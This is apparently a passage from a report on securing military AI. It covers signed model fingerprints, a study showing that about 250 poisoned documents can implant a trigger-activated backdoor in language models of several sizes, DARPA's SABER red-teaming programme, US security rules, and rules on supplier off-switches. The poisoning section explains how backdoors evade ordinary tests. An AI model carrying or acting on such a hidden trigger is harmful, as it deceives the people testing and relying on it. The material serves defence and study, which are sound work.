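Live inputs are particularly hard to protect because the enemy controls part of what the sensors see. Encryption can show that a video came unaltered from the army's own drone, but the drone may have filmed a decoy.

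### How a signed fingerprint reveals a changed model

A file's fingerprint, which programmers call a hash, is a short number calculated from its entire contents. Suppose the vehicle model had only four weights: 12, 7, 30 and 5. To make a crude fingerprint, a developer could multiply the first by 1, the second by 2 and so on, add the results, and keep the remainder after dividing by 97:

12 + 14 + 90 + 20 = 136, which leaves 39.

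If an intruder changes the third weight from 30 to 31, the calculation becomes

12 + 14 + 93 + 20 = 139, which leaves 42.

The drone's software repeats the calculation before it loads the model. If the result is 42 instead of the expected 39, the software doesn't load the file. This toy method has only 97 possible results, so many different models would share a fingerprint. SHA-256, a common real method, has about 10⁷⁷ possible results and is designed to make it impractical to find a second file with the same fingerprint.

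An intruder who can replace the model might also replace the expected fingerprint, so the developer signs the fingerprint, using a secret number called the private key to calculate a signature from it. The drone holds a matching public key, which can check a signature but not create one. An intruder can calculate that the altered model has the fingerprint 42 but can't produce a valid signature for it without the private key. The protection lasts only as long as the private key stays secret and nobody finds a mathematical way to forge a signature without it.

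Now suppose the intruder acted earlier and corrupted the training images, so that training produced the weights 12, 7, 31 and 5. The developer, unaware of the corruption, calculates a fingerprint of 42 and signs it. The drone also calculates 42, finds a valid signature and loads the model. The check only establishes that the file has not changed since the developer signed it, so it can't reveal whether the signed model was sound.

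Developers can narrow this gap by signing data earlier. If the drone that films a vehicle signs each image immediately, developers can detect later changes to it. A record of origin can then list who labelled the image, who altered it and which model was trained on it. If investigators discover that an annotator's account was compromised, they can find the images labelled from it and retrain the model without them. But a signature can't show that the vehicle in the image was a decoy.

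An out-of-date model can also have a valid signature. If last year's version had a serious fault, an intruder might reinstall it with its original signature. The drone's software should therefore check the version number too, but still let authorised staff restore an earlier version if an update fails.

### Data poisoning

Unlike a careless annotator, someone who poisons a dataset chooses the errors for their effect. The attacker may want to make the model worse in general, which testers have a fair chance of noticing, or to plant a backdoor, which is harder to find. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and then does what the attacker wants. Ordinary tests are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the model can pass them all.

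Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data. This was reassuring for large language models, because even 0.1% of their data is an enormous amount of text. A team mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

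They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Larger models received more text, in proportion to their size. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, and trained each configuration three times to allow for chance. The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

They then gave each model 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and measured how unpredictable its continuations were. The backdoor did not work reliably in any model trained on 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough in models of every size, even though the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The models produced normal text when the trigger was absent.

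The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned share was

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%.

An attacker who needed 0.1% would have had to supply 260 million tokens, about 600 times as many.

In fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a finished model to a task, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. This held when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. An army that fine-tunes a commercial model on its own reports therefore can't rely on a large amount of clean data to cancel the effect of a few poisoned examples.

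The study does not show that anyone could take over a military chatbot this way. Making a model produce gibberish is a simple effect, and Anthropic notes that earlier research found more complex effects harder to achieve. The pattern may not hold for the largest commercial models, which probably have far more than 13 billion weights. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor. The study covered only language models, so the figure of 250 does not apply to an image recogniser.

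An attacker would also have to get the documents into the training data. This may be feasible for a commercial language model, because its makers collect text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Armed forces can guard their own images more closely, but they rely on outside annotators and sometimes use images from the web.

Spot checks are a weak defence against so few poisoned documents. If a dataset of 10 million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, an auditor who reads 10,000 at random has about a 22% chance of seeing at least one. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to read about 120,000, and would still have to recognise a poisoned document. Developers therefore need software that filters the whole dataset, and records of where the documents came from so that they can exclude sources they have no reason to trust. After training, they can also check the model for hidden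 behaviour.

Publishing research on data poisoning could help attackers. Anthropic argues that it helps defenders more, because attackers must choose their poisoned documents first, and defenders can then inspect both the training data and the trained model. That advantage depends on access to both, which an army that rents a commercial model may not have.

*AI Integrity* (2026) proposes that the US government fund regular exercises in which expert teams try to compromise models at leading AI companies, starting with one or two volunteers. The teams would need people who understand machine learning and people who can imitate a hostile state's intruders, and few people have both skills. The paper says it is unclear how to run such an exercise for poisoning in the first stage of training.

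### DARPA's attempt to measure the danger

Most demonstrations of attacks on AI have taken place in laboratories, where researchers control the data and can see inside the model. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental technology for the Pentagon, wants to know which attacks would work in the field. *SABER*, the agency's web page on its Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness programme, describes the security risks of battlefield systems that use AI as largely unknown.

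SABER is building a red team that attacks existing military systems with their owners' cooperation. The programme manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had focused too much on the model. An enemy might also interfere with a system's surroundings, its sensors, its data links or the computer that runs the model. The red team may combine physical deception, manipulation of the AI, network intrusion and electronic warfare. An attack counts only if it affects the AI, so simply shutting down a radio would be outside the programme.

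*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) describes two planned nine-month rounds of four experiments each. In the first round, an uncrewed ground vehicle drives itself across difficult terrain while the red team tries to slow it down. In the second, a drone tries to complete a reconnaissance or strike mission without operator control while the red team tries to make it fail.

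The main score measures the red team's effectiveness:

*R* = 1 / (*aP* + *bT* + *cC*)

For the ground vehicle, *P* is average speed under attack divided by normal speed. *T* and *C* are the time and money needed to produce the attack, on a common scale. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* add up to 1. *R* is higher when the team does more damage, or does it faster or more cheaply.

If the vehicle normally averages 20 km/h and the red team slows it to 12, *P* is 0.6. With *T* at 0.8, *C* at 0.4 and weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, *R* = 1 / (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1) ≈ 1.67. SABER's goal for the last experiment in each round is a 40% improvement on the first. The team could reach it here by cutting time and cost by about 57%, without slowing the vehicle any further. That would be useful to know, because cheap and quick attacks are more likely in a war. But a commander deciding whether to use the vehicle also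 needs to see the speeds.

DARPA does not appear to have published any results from SABER by early December 2026. It solicited proposals in March 2025, but the known contracts date from 2026. BAE Systems won $3.9 million and Lockheed Martin $4.7 million in February, according to Military Aerospace's *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year contract in May for work on physical attacks. Kitware's work may therefore last until 2028, although SABER concerns systems that the Pentagon could field within one to three years.

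SABER also leaves out language models. Bastian said industry was already red-teaming those but neglecting the older kinds of machine learning in vehicles and weapons. According to his presentation, the Pentagon also had no testing ground for this work and no proper guidelines for certifying the people who do it, and a single programme may not fill those gaps.

### American security rules for AI

The Pentagon's general cybersecurity rules already require officials to assess and authorise every system, whether or not it uses AI. The tailoring guide of July 2025 adapts these rules to AI systems, from design to disposal. It is guidance, so each organisation can choose the measures that suit its system and decide how much risk to tolerate. It does not apply to systems already in use, but organisations should consult it when they update those systems and in their yearly reviews.

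The guide calls for records of the data's origin and reliability, integrity checks on models, and an inventory of software components. Suppliers have to meet the same security standards as the organisation that uses the system. If a scan finds a serious weakness, administrators fix it, and the developers then test the model again because the repair may have changed how it runs. For instance, a new version of an image-processing library could fix a security flaw but also slightly alter the pictures that the vehicle model receives.

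If administrators can't fix a serious weakness before deployment, the authorising official can either refuse permission or approve the system, justifying the decision in writing and recording the remaining risk. Chiulli held this role for NGC2, and the memo shows why the official needs some independence from a project's schedule.

The manual on cyber developmental testing has applied since 25 February 2026. According to Jamison, it requires organisations to plan, pay for and report such tests from early research to updates after fielding. Testers examine whether a system can prevent, detect and analyse attacks, and recover from them. Their results inform the decision to authorise the system. Tests of detection should reveal a fault like NGC2's missing logs, because defenders can't analyse events that nobody recorded. The manual also increases the need for qualified testers, whom the Pentagon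 already struggles to find.

The September 2026 software instruction, which requires developers to treat AI-written code as unverified, is also meant to prevent leaks. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that staff may not enter non-public code, technical drawings or documentation into generative AI services that the Pentagon neither runs nor has approved. When it uses approved services to develop its own software, the Pentagon wants contracts that stop suppliers from training outside models on its data or prompts. Developers remain accountable for AI-written code, and the requirement for human approval also covers security functions. If an AI tool rewrote NGC2's login system, for example, a person would have to check the new code before soldiers relied on it.

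Other measures aim for speed and consistency. In September 2025 the Department of Defense announced a new approach to cybersecurity that relies on automation, continuous monitoring and the reuse of assessments across systems. Reuse saves time if two systems run the same software in the same way, but an assessment of a model on an isolated network is little evidence that the same model is secure on a soldier's tablet. In NSPM-11, his June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, President Trump ordered a joint strategy, due by 3 October, with minimum AI security practices for the military and intelligence agencies.

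Congress can also control a programme by withholding funds. The Washington Times (2025) reported in December that the 2026 defence bill, as it then stood, would hold back half of NGC2's development funds until Congress had enough proof that the system worked. That proof would also need to cover security, since a network can deliver messages correctly and still let unauthorised people read them. The Army has requested $4 billion for fiscal year 2027 to continue testing and building NGC2.

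### Whether a supplier may switch a system off

Suppliers often have legitimate access to the systems they sell. A company that runs a model on its own servers can update it, restrict it or switch it off, and troops may not notice until the model stops answering or its answers change.

NSPM-11, a White House memorandum, directs the Pentagon and intelligence agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. They must also ensure that nobody can make material changes to such a system "without Federal Government knowledge and approval".

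It is unclear whether the wording on approval covers only changes or switching off as well. The White House's fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) applies the approval requirement to all of these actions. On that reading, a supplier could keep a remote off switch if it promised to ask before using it, but if approval covers only changes, the supplier could not have one at all.

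As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, including subcontractors. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year, such as for an urgent operation or testing, and must report each exception to two of the president's advisers within 30 days.

The government mainly argues that troops need to know a tool will be available when they need it. The memorandum criticises earlier administrations for depending on single suppliers and calls for a supply chain that nobody can cut in a conflict. If a company could disable a drone's target recogniser during a battle, its managers would have power over the operation despite being outside the chain of command. A remote switch is also a security weakness, because an intruder who broke into the company could use it. An unapproved update can do harm even if the supplier means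 well, because the approved test results apply only to the old version.

One argument against strict limits is that they can delay repairs. A supplier is often the first to learn of a flaw in its model. If it issues one important fix a month and the government takes ten days to approve each, troops will be using a model with a known flaw about a third of the time. The supplier may also be the first to discover that someone has poisoned the model, and might want to stop every copy at once.

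Some people also see a supplier's ability to restrict a model as a check on the government. The Pentagon has told suppliers to accept "any lawful use", so a company that objects to a lawful but dangerous use would have little bargaining power left. EPIC, a privacy group, says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 only "pays lip service" to civil liberties. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI leaves Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. Neither objection is specifically about off switches. The government answers that commanders and agency heads are responsible for keeping to the law and, unlike a company's managers, answer to elected leaders. But that accountability is a safeguard only if courts, Congress or inspectors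 can find out how the military uses the model.

Signatures could meet part of the concern about repairs. The supplier would sign each update to show where it came from, and the government would add its own signature after testing. The drone would load only a model with both signatures. The supplier and the government could agree in advance on a shorter set of tests for emergencies, and a military officer could have the power to suspend the model as soon as the supplier reports a serious flaw. The memorandum does not forbid this, because its limits apply to companies and adversaries, not to the armed forces. It also defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system, so the armed forces will need people who can do both without the supplier.

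A contract can forbid a company to switch off a model on its own servers, but the company could still do it. To remove that ability, the government would need its own copy of the weights on computers it controls, and staff who can run them. Each extra copy also gives spies another chance to steal the weights. NSPM-11 tells agencies to offer willing companies help protecting their models, including shared threat intelligence, joint red-team exercises and support with vetting staff. The government's own copies would need at least as much protection as the companies' models, starting with the access limits and logs that NGC2's prototype lacked.
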